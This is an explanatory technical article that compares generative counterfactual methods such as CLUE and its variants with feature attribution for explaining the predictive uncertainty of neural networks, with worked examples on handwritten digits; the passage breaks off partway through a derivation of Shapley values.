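# Explaining uncertainty in neural networks: generative counterfactuals compared with feature attribution

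## What does it mean to explain a neural network's uncertainty?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets so that the outputs fit a collection of examples. A network that sorts inputs into classes usually outputs a probability for each class. Predictive uncertainty is how unsure the network is about its output for one input, and explaining it means finding which parts of the input cause it. Work on this problem is fairly recent. In the Cambridge master's thesis *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Antorán Cabiscol (2019) knew of only one earlier method designed for it. There are now two families of methods. Generative counterfactual methods build a similar input on which the network is confident, using a second model that has learned what inputs look like. Feature attribution methods assign each part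 of the input a share of the uncertainty and don't need a second model.

Suppose a network reads a handwritten digit whose two upper strokes almost meet, and it gives 52% to "9" and 48% to "4". Most research on explaining neural networks deals with questions like why the network chose 9. To explain why the network is so unsure, an explanation of uncertainty should identify what in the image makes both readings plausible.

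A network's uncertainty about its prediction is different from uncertainty about the explanation of that prediction, though the two are easily confused. LIME, a widely used tool, explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the network's behaviour on randomly altered copies of the input. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that LIME's ranking of the important features can change considerably with the random alterations and the number of copies. This instability is a defect of the tool and can occur even when the network is certain of its prediction. According to *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), knowing why a system is uncertain helps people understand its limits and reduce its uncertainty, while knowing how uncertain an explanation is helps them decide how much to rely on it.

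### Measuring the uncertainty and splitting it

An ordinary network has one value for each weight, so its probabilities don't show whether another network, trained equally well on the same data, would make the same prediction. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over its weights, which favours values that fit the training data and are consistent with some prior assumptions about the weights. Computing this distribution exactly is possible only for the simplest networks. In practice, one draws many sets of weights from an approximation to it, runs the input through the network with each set, and averages the predictions. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020), which introduced Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), used 300 stored sets of weights for its digit classifier and 100 for each of its networks on tabular data.

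One can get much the same result more simply with an ensemble, by training several networks separately on the same task and averaging their outputs. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) treats such ensembles as the gold standard for the quality of the uncertainty estimate and places them among the most computationally demanding methods. The difference between the two approaches hardly matters for what follows, because both give a set of members whose predictions may disagree.

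Disagreement makes it possible to separate two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and suitable training data can reduce it. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) gives two ways of splitting a prediction's total uncertainty into these two parts.

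For classification the measure is entropy. If a prediction gives class $k$ the probability $p(k)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p(k)\,\log_2 p(k)$$

which is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when two classes have half each. Let $M$ members predict $p_1, \dots, p_M$, and let $\bar p$ be their average. Then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members is the aleatoric part, since it measures how unsure each member is on its own. The remainder, $I$, is the epistemic part, which is the mutual information between the label and the weights. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as the reduction in uncertainty about the label that would come from knowing the model's parameters. For an ensemble, this is the average reduction from learning which member to believe.

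Suppose an ensemble has two members that classify an image as "4" or "9". If both output (0.5, 0.5), the average is also (0.5, 0.5), so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the aleatoric part is 1 bit and the epistemic part is 0. Both members find the two classes equally likely, so the uncertainty comes from the ambiguity of the image. If one member instead outputs (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the average and the total stay the same, but each member's entropy is 0, so the whole bit is epistemic. Less extreme outputs give a mixture of the two. With (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), each member has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, which leaves about 0.53 bits for the disagreement between them.

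A user who sees only the averaged output cannot tell these cases apart, although they call for different remedies. More examples of such digits should resolve the uncertainty when the members' predictions conflict, but will not help when each member's own prediction for the image is uncertain. Antorán Cabiscol observes that irreducible uncertainty may mean that the data lack an input feature needed for accurate prediction, or that the measurements are unreliable.

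In regression, where the network predicts a quantity, variance takes the place of entropy. Each member outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and with $\bar\mu$ as the average of the means the total variance is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2$$

The average of the predicted variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the predicted means is the epistemic part. If one member predicts a journey of 10 minutes with variance 1, and another predicts 14 minutes with variance 3, the aleatoric part is 2, the epistemic part is 4 and the total is 6. Variances are in squared units (here square minutes), so people often report the square root of the total, which is about 2.4 minutes.

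Depeweg and colleagues tested the entropy split on synthetic data. They drew 750 inputs clustered around −4, 0 and 4, with few in between, and made the noise in the target vary with the input. Estimated epistemic uncertainty was high in the gaps between the clusters, where a new label would be most informative. Total uncertainty did not single out these gaps, because noise dominated it elsewhere. This is a toy problem with a single input, and the split works less well in harder settings. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the chosen model class and features.

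### An attribution and a counterfactual for the same digit

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to an output, usually the score of the predicted class. The output can also be the entropy or the variance, in which case the numbers describe contributions to the uncertainty. Schiller and Chiaburu (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, call the results uncertainty attributions. For the digit between 4 and 9, the explanation would be a heat map laid over the original image. Ideally, the strongest colour would appear around the narrow gap at the top, with hardly any on the long stem, which both digits share.

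In *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Iversen, Witzke and colleagues explain uncertainty in regression. They give the network a second output for the variance and apply standard attribution tools to that output, including Shapley values, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. They call the approach variance feature attribution (VFA).

A counterfactual explanation shows how a different input would have changed a model's output. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that an income 10% higher would have brought approval. A counterfactual explanation of uncertainty instead shows the original input beside a similar one on which the model is confident. For the ambiguous digit, this could be a picture with the same slant and stem but with the gap closed,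 which the network confidently classifies as a 9. It could also be a picture with the gap wide open, a plain 4. By comparing the two images, the reader sees that the gap made the network uncertain. This does not imply anything about cause and effect in the world. Antorán and colleagues state that they look for small changes to the input that lower the model's uncertainty, without explicit causal assumptions.

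The second picture is hard to produce because a network can be very confident about images that don't look like real digits. Images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, are 28 by 28 pixels, so each one is a list of 784 numbers. Almost every such list looks like television static. Realistic digits occupy a small region of the space of all possible images. This region is called the data manifold, and inputs outside it are off-manifold. Antorán and colleagues changed the pixels of an uncertain digit in the direction that lowered its entropy fastest. The result was a noisy image with low entropy, and some of the changed pixels are always black in real digits. Such an image doesn't show what was wrong with the original.

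The remedy is an auxiliary generative model, a separate model of what inputs look like that is trained only to produce explanations. CLUE uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), which has an encoder network that compresses an image to a short code (20 numbers in the MNIST experiments) and a decoder network that rebuilds an image from a code. The space of all codes is called the latent space. Because the decoder is trained to produce digits, a small change to the code usually gives a slightly different digit, whereas changing the 784 pixels independently can give static. CLUE searches the latent space for a code whose image is close to the original and gets a high-confidence prediction from the classifier.

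### Why explain the uncertainty at all?

Antorán and colleagues argue against explaining a network's prediction when the network is unsure, even if the uncertainty is reported alongside it. An uncertain prediction may well be wrong, and it may depend more on accidents of training, such as the random starting weights or the random grouping of examples into batches, than on any pattern in the input. An explanation of the prediction would then disproportionately reflect those accidents. They therefore propose using ordinary attribution to explain predictions when the network is confident, and CLUE to explain the uncertainty when it is not. In their experiments, they set the threshold so that CLUE was used for roughly the most uncertain 20% of test inputs.

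They also expect practical benefits. A data scientist building a model to predict loan defaults could find out which groups are under-represented in the training data and collect more data from them. A doctor whose decision tool reports high uncertainty about a patient could examine the features that the model treats as anomalous. They offer these examples as illustrations and did not test either in a trial.

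The claim that uncertain predictions get poor explanations has since gained some experimental support. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) sorted test inputs from three tabular datasets into groups of low, medium and high epistemic uncertainty. They computed attributions of the prediction before and after adding slight noise to the inputs, then used Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings, to measure how well the two feature rankings agreed. On all three datasets, agreement was best in the low group, a little worse in the medium group and much worse in the high group.

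The size of the effect varies, though. In a further test with random forests (collections of decision trees), leaving out the more uncertain half of the inputs raised the average agreement from 0.82 to 0.94 on a dataset of dry beans, but only from 0.74 to 0.78 on one of wine quality, where the labels are subjective ratings. With a small neural network and LIME, the gains were smaller still, and agreement on the wine data fell from 0.75 to 0.73. Mikriukov and colleagues also replaced the features that the explanation ranked highest with typical values. Predictions changed much more for inputs with low epistemic uncertainty, and they conclude that explanations of those inputs are more faithful. The test is somewhat biased against uncertain inputs, because a confident prediction can fall further than one near fifty-fifty, so some of the difference would probably appear even if the explanations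 were equally good.

Even taken at face value, these results support only half of the argument. They make it likely that explanations of predictions get worse where epistemic uncertainty is high, but they do not establish that explanations of the uncertainty, which come from the same network, are any more stable there. There are also other ways to handle difficult inputs. Mikriukov and colleagues would spend more computation on them or leave them unexplained. Zhu and colleagues reject explanations where epistemic uncertainty is high and treat the uncertainty itself as useful information, because it indicates that the model has had too little training there.

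Iversen and colleagues have a different reason for explaining uncertainty, which is that the features driving a prediction can differ from those driving its noise. This reason seems stronger because it holds even when the prediction's own explanation is good. In their example, a model's predictions may be less certain for some age groups even though the training data cover all ages evenly, and an explanation of the predicted value would not show this. An expert who knows that age is behind the uncertainty can judge whether it matters in the case at hand.

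They also object that the existing methods are hard to adopt. CLUE needs a generative model trained on the inputs and a new search for every explanation. Attribution to a variance output needs no such search, and it is "lightweight" in the sense that it needs no generative model of the inputs. It may still need a lot of computation. KernelSHAP, one of the tools that Iversen and colleagues apply to the variance, requires thousands of model evaluations for a single input, according to Mikriukov and colleagues.

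## How does a generative model produce a counterfactual explanation of uncertainty?

CLUE searches for a version of an input that makes the network more confident, while keeping the network fixed. It changes the input only through the VAE, which was trained on the inputs without labels or the network's predictions.

The network's uncertainty score must be differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how a tiny change in the input would raise or lower it. Entropy and standard deviation both qualify. CLUE therefore also works with an ordinary, non-Bayesian network, though that network's score reflects only noise in the data. Antorán and colleagues trained such networks on all five of their datasets, and CLUE lowered the networks' uncertainty there too.

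### The search in latent space

Let $x_0$ be the uncertain image, $z$ a code, and $\mu_\theta(z)$ the image that the decoder produces from that code. The search has six steps:

1. Run $x_0$ through the encoder to get a starting code $z_0$.
2. Decode the current code into an image $x = \mu_\theta(z)$.
3. Run $x$ through the network and compute the uncertainty $\mathcal{H}$ of the prediction.
4. Add a penalty $d(x, x_0)$, which grows as the new image departs from the original.
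5. Calculate which small change to the code lowers this sum fastest, and move the code a short way in that direction.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the sum stops falling, then decode the final code. The resulting image is the counterfactual.

The sum of uncertainty and penalty is the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \mathcal{H}\big(y \mid \mu_\theta(z)\big) + d\big(\mu_\theta(z),\, x_0\big)$$

Step 5 is where CLUE differs from changing the pixels directly. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the code is

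$$\nabla_z \mathcal{L} = J(z)^{\top}\, \nabla_x\big[\mathcal{H}(y \mid x) + d(x, x_0)\big]$$

where $J(z)$ contains the derivative of every pixel with respect to every number in the code. For MNIST it has 784 rows and 20 columns. The gradient on the right has one number per pixel, and multiplying by $J(z)^{\top}$ turns these 784 numbers into 20. If the decoder leaves a corner pixel black whatever the code is, that pixel's row in $J(z)$ is all zeros, and the network's response to the pixel drops out of the calculation. This is how the VAE prevents the static that appears when one follows the gradient in pixel space.

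Antorán and colleagues minimise the loss with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts its step sizes, using a learning rate of 0.1. The search runs for 3 to 35 iterations and stops early if three iterations in a row each lower the loss by less than 1% of its starting value.

They also tested whether the starting point matters by comparing the encoder's code with a code of all zeros. On MNIST, starting from the encoder's code gave counterfactuals that removed about as much uncertainty with smaller changes to the image. The benefit was slight on a credit-default dataset and absent on the other three datasets. Their explanation is that the encoder's code already lies close to a minimum of the distance from the original input, and the effect of the entropy may be too weak to move the search far from it. Most features then stay as they were.

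There is a mathematical reason to expect a weak pull at the start. With two classes, the slope of the entropy with respect to the probability $p$ of one class is

$$\frac{dH}{dp} = \log_2 \frac{1-p}{p}$$

The slope of the entropy is zero at $p = 0.5$, where the entropy is highest. At 52% the slope is about −0.12 bits per unit of probability, compared with −3.17 at 90%. The entropy therefore guides the search least for the inputs that most need an explanation. *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) mentions a similar plateau in REVISE, a method that searches a VAE's latent space for counterfactuals of the predicted class. That plateau occurs near decision boundaries, where a network switches from one class to another.

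### The distance penalty

The penalty has two parts, each with its own weight:

$$d(x, x_0) = \lambda_x \lVert x - x_0 \rVert_1 + \lambda_y\, d_y\big(f(x), f(x_0)\big)$$

The $\lambda_x$ term keeps the new input close to the original. It uses the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes in all features. Antorán and colleagues chose it to encourage sparse explanations, meaning ones that change few features. Suppose that changing one pixel by 0.8 would lower the entropy as much as changing eight pixels by 0.1 each. The L1 distance is 0.8 in both cases. A sum of squares would be 0.64 for the single pixel and only 0.08 for the eight, so it would favour faint changes all over the image. With the L1 distance, changing a pixel is worthwhile only if it lowers the entropy by more than $\lambda_x$ per unit of change. This would hold exactly only if the pixels could change independently. The decoder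 changes many of them at once, so a CLUE image can still contain faint changes that have little to do with the uncertainty.

A constructed example shows what $\lambda_x$ does. Suppose the digit between 4 and 9 has only three candidates. The original has an uncertainty of 0.9 and a distance of 0. A version with the gap closed has an uncertainty of 0.2 and a distance of 4. A completely redrawn, textbook 9 has an uncertainty of 0.05 and a distance of 9. Each candidate's loss is its uncertainty plus $\lambda_x$ times its distance.

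| $\lambda_x$ | Original | Gap closed | Textbook 9 | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 2.75 | Original |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.95 | Gap closed |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.14 | Textbook 9 |

Closing the gap lowers the uncertainty by 0.7 over a distance of 4, or 0.175 per unit. Going on to the textbook 9 lowers it by another 0.15 over a further distance of 5, or 0.03 per unit. Any weight on distance between 0.03 and 0.175 therefore produces a digit with the gap closed and no further changes. With a weight of 0.01, the result is a clean 9 that has lost the character of the original, and the reader can't tell which of the many changes mattered. A weight of 0.3 leaves the input unchanged, so there is no explanation. If CLUE returns an image almost identical to the original, the weight may simply be too high, and a small change that removes the uncertainty may still exist.

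Antorán and colleagues choose $\lambda_x$ separately for each dataset, so that the uncertainty and the penalty have similar magnitudes. For MNIST the value is 25 divided by the 784 pixels, or about 0.03. For tabular data, they first rescale every continuous feature to have a standard deviation of 1. Changing a category, such as a person's sex, then adds as much to the penalty as moving a continuous feature by two standard deviations. This equivalence comes from how they encode categories as numbers, not from the network, but it influences which features an explanation changes.

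The $\lambda_y$ term penalises changes in the prediction, using cross-entropy for classification and squared error for regression. In the main experiments $\lambda_y$ is 0, so the ambiguous digit may turn into a 9 or a 4, whichever has the lower loss. Raising $\lambda_y$ made CLUE change the predicted class less often, and a strong penalty generally left more of the uncertainty in place. On three of the tabular datasets, however, CLUE removed more uncertainty with a small penalty than with none. On MNIST, with $\lambda_y$ around 0.7, the network's predictions matched the true labels more often for the counterfactuals than for the original images. This did not happen on the other datasets.

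### Showing the difference

The reader needs to see what changed as well as the new input. For images, CLUE computes the difference $\Delta x = x_{\text{CLUE}} - x_0$ at each pixel and displays $|\Delta x| \cdot \Delta x$, which squares the size of the change and keeps its sign. A change of 0.8 becomes 0.64 and a change of 0.1 becomes 0.01, so faint changes nearly disappear. Positive values mark where adding ink would make the network more certain, and negative values mark where removing ink would. On the ambiguous digit, a positive mark across the gap would mean that closing the gap reduces the network's uncertainty.

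For tabular data, CLUE expresses each change in percentiles of the training data. It highlights a continuous feature only if it has moved by at least 15 percentile points, and it highlights every change of category. For example, it highlights an income that moves from the 40th to the 60th percentile, but not one that moves from the 40th to the 52nd.

Both rules are meant to keep the VAE's small reconstruction errors out of the display. But they also hide small changes that the network may be very sensitive to, and they don't filter out large reconstruction errors.

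### Several answers for one input

The loss usually has several local minima. For the digit between 4 and 9, one minimum probably closes the gap and another opens it, and a search from a fixed starting point finds only one of them. Antorán and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to the starting code and run the search again. They show five counterfactuals for each of 11 uncertain digits. These all resemble the original but often depict different digits, so a user can learn from them which classes the network treats as plausible. In rare cases the search hardly lowered the uncertainty, which they attribute to an unlucky starting point.

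Random restarts give little control over where the search ends up. As Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021) point out in *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*, the restarts may all explore the same small region, or they may stray far from the original. Their δ-CLUE limits the search to a ball of radius $\delta$ around the original code $z_0$ and starts from random points inside it. Whenever a step leaves the ball, the method pulls the code straight back to the surface:

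$$z \leftarrow z_0 + \delta\, \frac{z - z_0}{\lVert z - z_0 \rVert_2}$$

If $\delta$ is 3.5 and a step takes the code to a distance of 5 from the original's code, the search moves it straight back toward the original's code until the distance is 3.5. Because this ball of radius $\delta$ already keeps the results near the original, Ley and colleagues first ran the search without the L1 penalty. When they restored the penalty with a weight of 0.03, the counterfactuals were much closer to the original images and only slightly more uncertain.

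Ley and colleagues tried δ-CLUE on the eight MNIST test digits with the highest uncertainty, running 100 searches for each digit at radii $\delta$ from 0.5 to 3.5. Larger balls contained counterfactuals with lower uncertainty, but these were further from the original. With a small ball, all 100 searches typically led to the same class, and nearly every solution lay on its surface, so the choice of $\delta$ largely determined how far the image changed. Larger balls gave more classes. For one of the digits, most of the counterfactuals were 7s and 9s, a good 2 turned up only late in the series, and there were no 1s, 3s or 6s. Ley and colleagues take this to suggest that 100 searches are too few. It could also mean that the ball contains no confident 1, 3 or 6, in which case more searches would not help.

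Many of the 100 results are near-duplicates, and a user has little use for forty versions of the same 9. ∇-CLUE (for "diverse CLUE") searches for $k$ counterfactuals together and rewards them for differing from one another:

$$\mathcal{L}(z_1, \dots, z_k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}(z_i) - \lambda_D\, D(z_1, \dots, z_k)$$

The diversity $D$ is the determinant of a matrix whose entry for counterfactuals $i$ and $j$ is $1/(1 + d_{ij})$, where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between their codes. For two counterfactuals this works out as

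$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{(1 + d_{12})^2}$$

Two codes have a diversity of 0 if they are identical, 0.75 if they are a distance of 1 apart, and about 0.94 at a distance of 3. Separating duplicates therefore earns a larger reward than pushing apart codes that already differ. After the search, the method discards any counterfactual whose uncertainty is still above the threshold, so the user may receive fewer than $k$.

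With sets of ten counterfactuals on MNIST and the credit data, raising $\lambda_D$ increased almost every other measure of diversity as well, and the average uncertainty rose only a little. ∇-CLUE also needed fewer counterfactuals than δ-CLUE to reach the same diversity. Each of these tests again used only the eight most uncertain inputs, and Ley and colleagues did not test whether people understand a network better with a diverse set than with a single counterfactual. (They also introduced a faster method, GLAM-CLUE, which learns one shift in latent space for a whole group of inputs.)

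Diversity and closeness both depend on how distance is measured, and simple distance measures can be misleading for images. Ley and colleagues shifted a digit sideways, up or diagonally and measured how far each copy was from the original. A shift of only 5 pixels made the distance large in both pixel space and latent space, even though a person would say that nothing had changed.

### Does the explanation describe the network or the VAE?

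CLUE never changes the original image itself. The search begins with the VAE's reconstruction of it, $\hat x_0 = \mu_\theta(z_0)$, which is always slightly different. The change that the reader sees is therefore the sum of two changes:

$$x_{\text{CLUE}} - x_0 = \underbrace{(\hat x_0 - x_0)}_{\text{reconstruction error}} + \underbrace{(x_{\text{CLUE}} - \hat x_0)}_{\text{change made by the search}}$$

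The reconstruction error would be the same for any network, because the VAE is trained independently of the network under study. If this error is large, the explanation mostly describes the VAE. This is the main objection to CLUE, and it is serious because the details that make a network's predictions uncertain are often unusual, and a VAE tends to smooth such details away.

Suppose a small VAE can reproduce only typical digits. When it encodes and decodes an image that could be a 4 or a 9, it closes the gap, straightens a wobble in the stem and thins a thick stroke. This reconstruction lowers the entropy from 0.9 to 0.3 before the search begins, and the search then lowers it to 0.2. The display marks all three changes alike. The drop to 0.3 shows that something among the lost details made the network uncertain. But only the VAE determined which details were lost, so the reader can't tell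 which one mattered.

Antorán and colleagues observed this effect when they varied the capacity of the VAE. With low-capacity VAEs, encoding and decoding alone removed much of the entropy of uncertain MNIST digits. The counterfactuals were certain, but they lay far from the originals and highlighted features that the VAE could not reproduce. Across the datasets, some explanations from small VAEs left the input unchanged, while others changed it substantially but barely lowered the uncertainty, and in effect mapped the reconstruction error. With larger VAEs, the reconstructions kept more of the original uncertainty, and the L1 distance between the originals and the counterfactuals fell while the counterfactuals remained just as certain. Higher-dimensional data required a larger latent space.

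Ley and colleagues found the same problem in their sets of counterfactuals. With fewer numbers in the code, the images became blurrier and the network became more confident about them, because the VAE produced generic, smooth shapes. The sets also became more diverse, which they attributed to the poor reconstructions. A diverse set can therefore result from a bad VAE, and the diversity score alone is not enough to detect this.

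Antorán and colleagues propose a more powerful VAE as the remedy. They argue that a shortage of labelled examples need not prevent this, because a VAE can learn from unlabelled data. This is a reasonable answer for handwriting or ordinary photographs, where unlabelled images are plentiful. It helps much less when the inputs themselves are scarce, as they would be for a rare disease. The wine dataset they use has only 1,438 training examples.

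The explanation is also weaker for epistemic uncertainty. This uncertainty often arises because the training data contained few similar inputs, and a VAE trained on the same data will reproduce the input badly for the same reason. Antorán and colleagues say that CLUE returns the nearest realistic counterpart to such an input. The difference between the two may well include the cause of the uncertainty, but it shows how the input differs from the VAE's training data, which is not necessarily what made the network uncertain. Unlabelled data would help only if they included the unusual inputs.

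The VAE's latent space can also be too large. If the latent code had as many numbers as the image has pixels, the decoder could learn to reproduce almost anything, including static, and would no longer restrict the search to realistic images. Well before that point, Ley and colleagues found that increasing the size of the latent space made the counterfactuals within a given radius more uncertain and left more of them at the edge of the ball.

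Even a VAE with suitable capacity has latent codes that don't correspond to realistic inputs. Antorán and colleagues plotted the network's entropy over a two-dimensional latent space for MNIST and found clusters of clear digits separated by regions where the decoder produced malformed ones. The network was uncertain about the malformed digits, so a search for low uncertainty would normally move away from them. This safeguard fails if the network is confident about a malformed image.

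Showing the reconstruction and reporting its uncertainty next to that of the original and the counterfactual would at least expose the worst cases. Antorán and colleagues do something similar in their capacity experiment, where they credit CLUE only with the fall in uncertainty from the reconstruction to the counterfactual. In the example above, that would be 0.1 out of a total fall of 0.7, and the user would know to distrust the picture.

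### Replacing the VAE with a newer generator

The evidence for CLUE and its successors comes from tabular data and small images. Ley and colleagues leave tests on small colour photographs and celebrity faces to future work, and suggest trying other generators on them. Diffusion models have since become the standard for counterfactual images in general. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) attributes this to their image quality and stable training, whereas VAEs tend to produce blurry images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and generates a new image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. The gradient of a classifier can steer these steps towards a chosen class.

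Most of this work explains why a network chose one class over another. CLUE does not yet seem to have an established diffusion version, although in principle one could steer the diffusion steps towards low entropy instead of a chosen class.

The closest attempt, *Explaining an image classifier with a generative model conditioned by uncertainty* (Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed, 2024), uses an older kind of generator, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which learns to distinguish these images from real ones and whose feedback improves the generator. Here the generator also receives the classifier's maximum softmax probability, the probability of its top class. For the digit between 4 and 9 this would be 0.52. After training, a user can set this probability to 0.7 and generate any number of images that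 should be difficult for the classifier. If the user lowers the probability but keeps the random numbers fixed, the same image becomes harder to classify, and the change suggests what is difficult for the classifier.

This is the reverse of CLUE, which makes a difficult image easier. Instead of running a search for each image, the method trains a generator for each new classifier, whereas CLUE can use one VAE for any number of networks trained on the same kind of data. The method gives the user an overview of difficult images, which CLUE does not provide, but it does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

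The results are preliminary, as Le Coz and colleagues acknowledge. They trained a classifier on MNIST after blurring or adding noise to a random half of the images, which lowered its accuracy on held-out digits from 98.5% to 93.2%. In the generated images, the main sources of difficulty appeared to be unusual shapes, noise and blur. The researchers had added the noise and blur themselves, so the method recovered two known sources of difficulty. But it controlled uncertainty only loosely. The classifier usually gave the generated image a probability close to 1 when they requested 1, but the values varied widely when they requested 0.7. Some images meant to show uncertainty therefore got confident predictions. CLUE does not have this problem, because it measures the network's uncertainty on the image at every step.

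Using a diffusion model instead of a VAE would probably give sharper images, but it would not remove the objection about the generator. To alter an existing image, diffusion methods typically add noise and then remove it under the classifier's guidance. The noise destroys detail, and the diffusion model replaces that detail using what it has learned about typical images. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports a test with an untrained classifier. The classifier's gradients carry no information about the classes, so the images were not expected to change meaningfully. The changes were small, but they still switched the class of almost 20% of the images. At least some of what a diffusion counterfactual shows can therefore come from the generator.

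Noise is a further difficulty, because the image is noisy at most intermediate steps and the network was trained on clean images. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) therefore applies the classifier to a cleaned-up version of the image at each step, which worked better in its experiments than applying it to the noisy one. This precaution seems even more necessary for uncertainty, since noise can itself make a network uncertain, and the search might end up explaining the noise.

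Normalizing flows address the problem of lost detail more directly. They are generative models that can be run exactly in reverse, so encoding and then decoding an image returns the same image. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains a flow on the level of agreement within an ensemble, which is closely related to epistemic uncertainty, but it looks for counterfactuals that change the predicted class and remain valid across many plausible models. Adapting a flow to CLUE would also have drawbacks. A flow's code has as many numbers as the input, so the search would not be constrained by a narrow latent space and would have to avoid unrealistic images by keeping to codes that have high probability under the flow.

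*DifCluE* (2025) clusters the codes of a diffusion autoencoder to find several distinct counterfactuals. It resembles ∇-CLUE in name and aim, but its counterfactuals explain the class rather than the uncertainty.

*Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025) uses a diffusion model as the classifier. The model reconstructs an image under each possible diagnosis and selects the diagnosis with the smallest error. It also estimates its own uncertainty, and accuracy improved when the experimenters left out the uncertain cases. Its counterfactual images show, for example, what a melanoma would look like as healthy skin. These images explain the diagnosis, not the uncertainty. If someone extended them to uncertainty, there would be no need to ask whether they describe the generator or the network, because the two are the same model.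 However, this approach can't explain a network that is already in use.

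## How can feature attribution be applied to an uncertainty score?

CLUE uses the gradient of the uncertainty to move a code through a VAE's latent space. The gradient of the uncertainty with respect to the input features can also serve as an explanation by itself.

### Sensitivity analysis

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, calculate how fast the uncertainty $U$ changes with feature $i$ at each of $N$ test inputs. They drop the signs and take the average:

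$$I_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial U(x_n)}{\partial x_{n,i}}\right|$$

They do this separately for the epistemic and the aleatoric standard deviation. Their Bayesian network takes a random number as an extra input, which represents influences that the data don't record. To estimate the two standard deviations, they run each test input through 200 sampled sets of weights with 200 random numbers each, or 40,000 passes.

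They first tried the method on 500 synthetic points from a function whose noise they controlled:

$$y = 7\sin(x_1) + 3\,\lvert\cos(x_2/2)\rvert\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise, so $x_1$ sets the shape of the function and $x_2$ sets the noise level. The points become sparser as $x_1$ grows. The analysis correctly linked the aleatoric uncertainty to $x_2$ and the epistemic uncertainty to $x_1$.

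Even in this example, the gradient can miss the cause of the uncertainty. The noise is greatest at $x_2 = 0$, where its standard deviation is 3, but the slope there is zero. For an input at that point, the gradient of a perfectly trained model would give $x_2$ no importance, although $x_2$ is the reason for the high noise. Averaging over many inputs hides the problem because the slope is nonzero almost everywhere else. The method therefore works better for ranking features across a whole dataset than for explaining one input.

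A dataset from a ship's gas turbine shows a similar limitation. The temperature and pressure of the air entering the compressor had high epistemic sensitivity but hardly any influence on the prediction. Depeweg and colleagues explain that both features have the same value throughout the dataset, so the network has no data on what happens when they change. An operator should know this, but these two features can't explain why the network is less certain about one recorded input than about another.

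The method fails on images. Following the gradient from an uncertain MNIST digit produced the low-entropy noise described in the first section, and when Antorán and colleagues averaged the gradients over the whole test set, the map of important pixels looked like white noise. This is probably because many tiny effects add up. Suppose the entropy changes by only 0.01 bits per unit of brightness at each of the 784 pixels. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that reduces entropy would then lower it by about 0.78 bits, although each pixel would contribute only 0.001 bits.

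Classification with two classes has a further problem. The total entropy then depends on the input only through the predicted probability $p$ of one class, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x H = \log_2\!\frac{1-p}{p}\;\nabla_x p$$

With two classes, the gradient of the uncertainty is the gradient of the prediction multiplied by the same number at every pixel. A heat map of its magnitude therefore ranks the pixels exactly as a heat map for the prediction does, and adds no information about the uncertainty. As the previous section showed, this multiplier is close to zero for the most ambiguous images, so they also contribute least to an average over images. With more classes, or for the epistemic part of the uncertainty alone, the two gradients can rank the pixels differently.

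### Dividing the uncertainty among the features

Shapley values and integrated gradients measure how much each feature contributes to the difference in output between an input and a baseline, which is a reference input. Both methods satisfy completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to this difference.

Suppose a regression network with a mean output and a variance output has learned

$$\mu = 4x_3, \qquad \sigma^2 = 1 + x_1^2 + x_1x_2$$

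The variance is 3 at the input $(1, 1, 1)$ and 1 at the baseline $(0, 0, 0)$, so the difference to divide among the features is 2.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In this case the players are features, and the payoff $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. Absent features take their baseline values. One adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each feature makes. With $d$ features, the share of feature $j$ is

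$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

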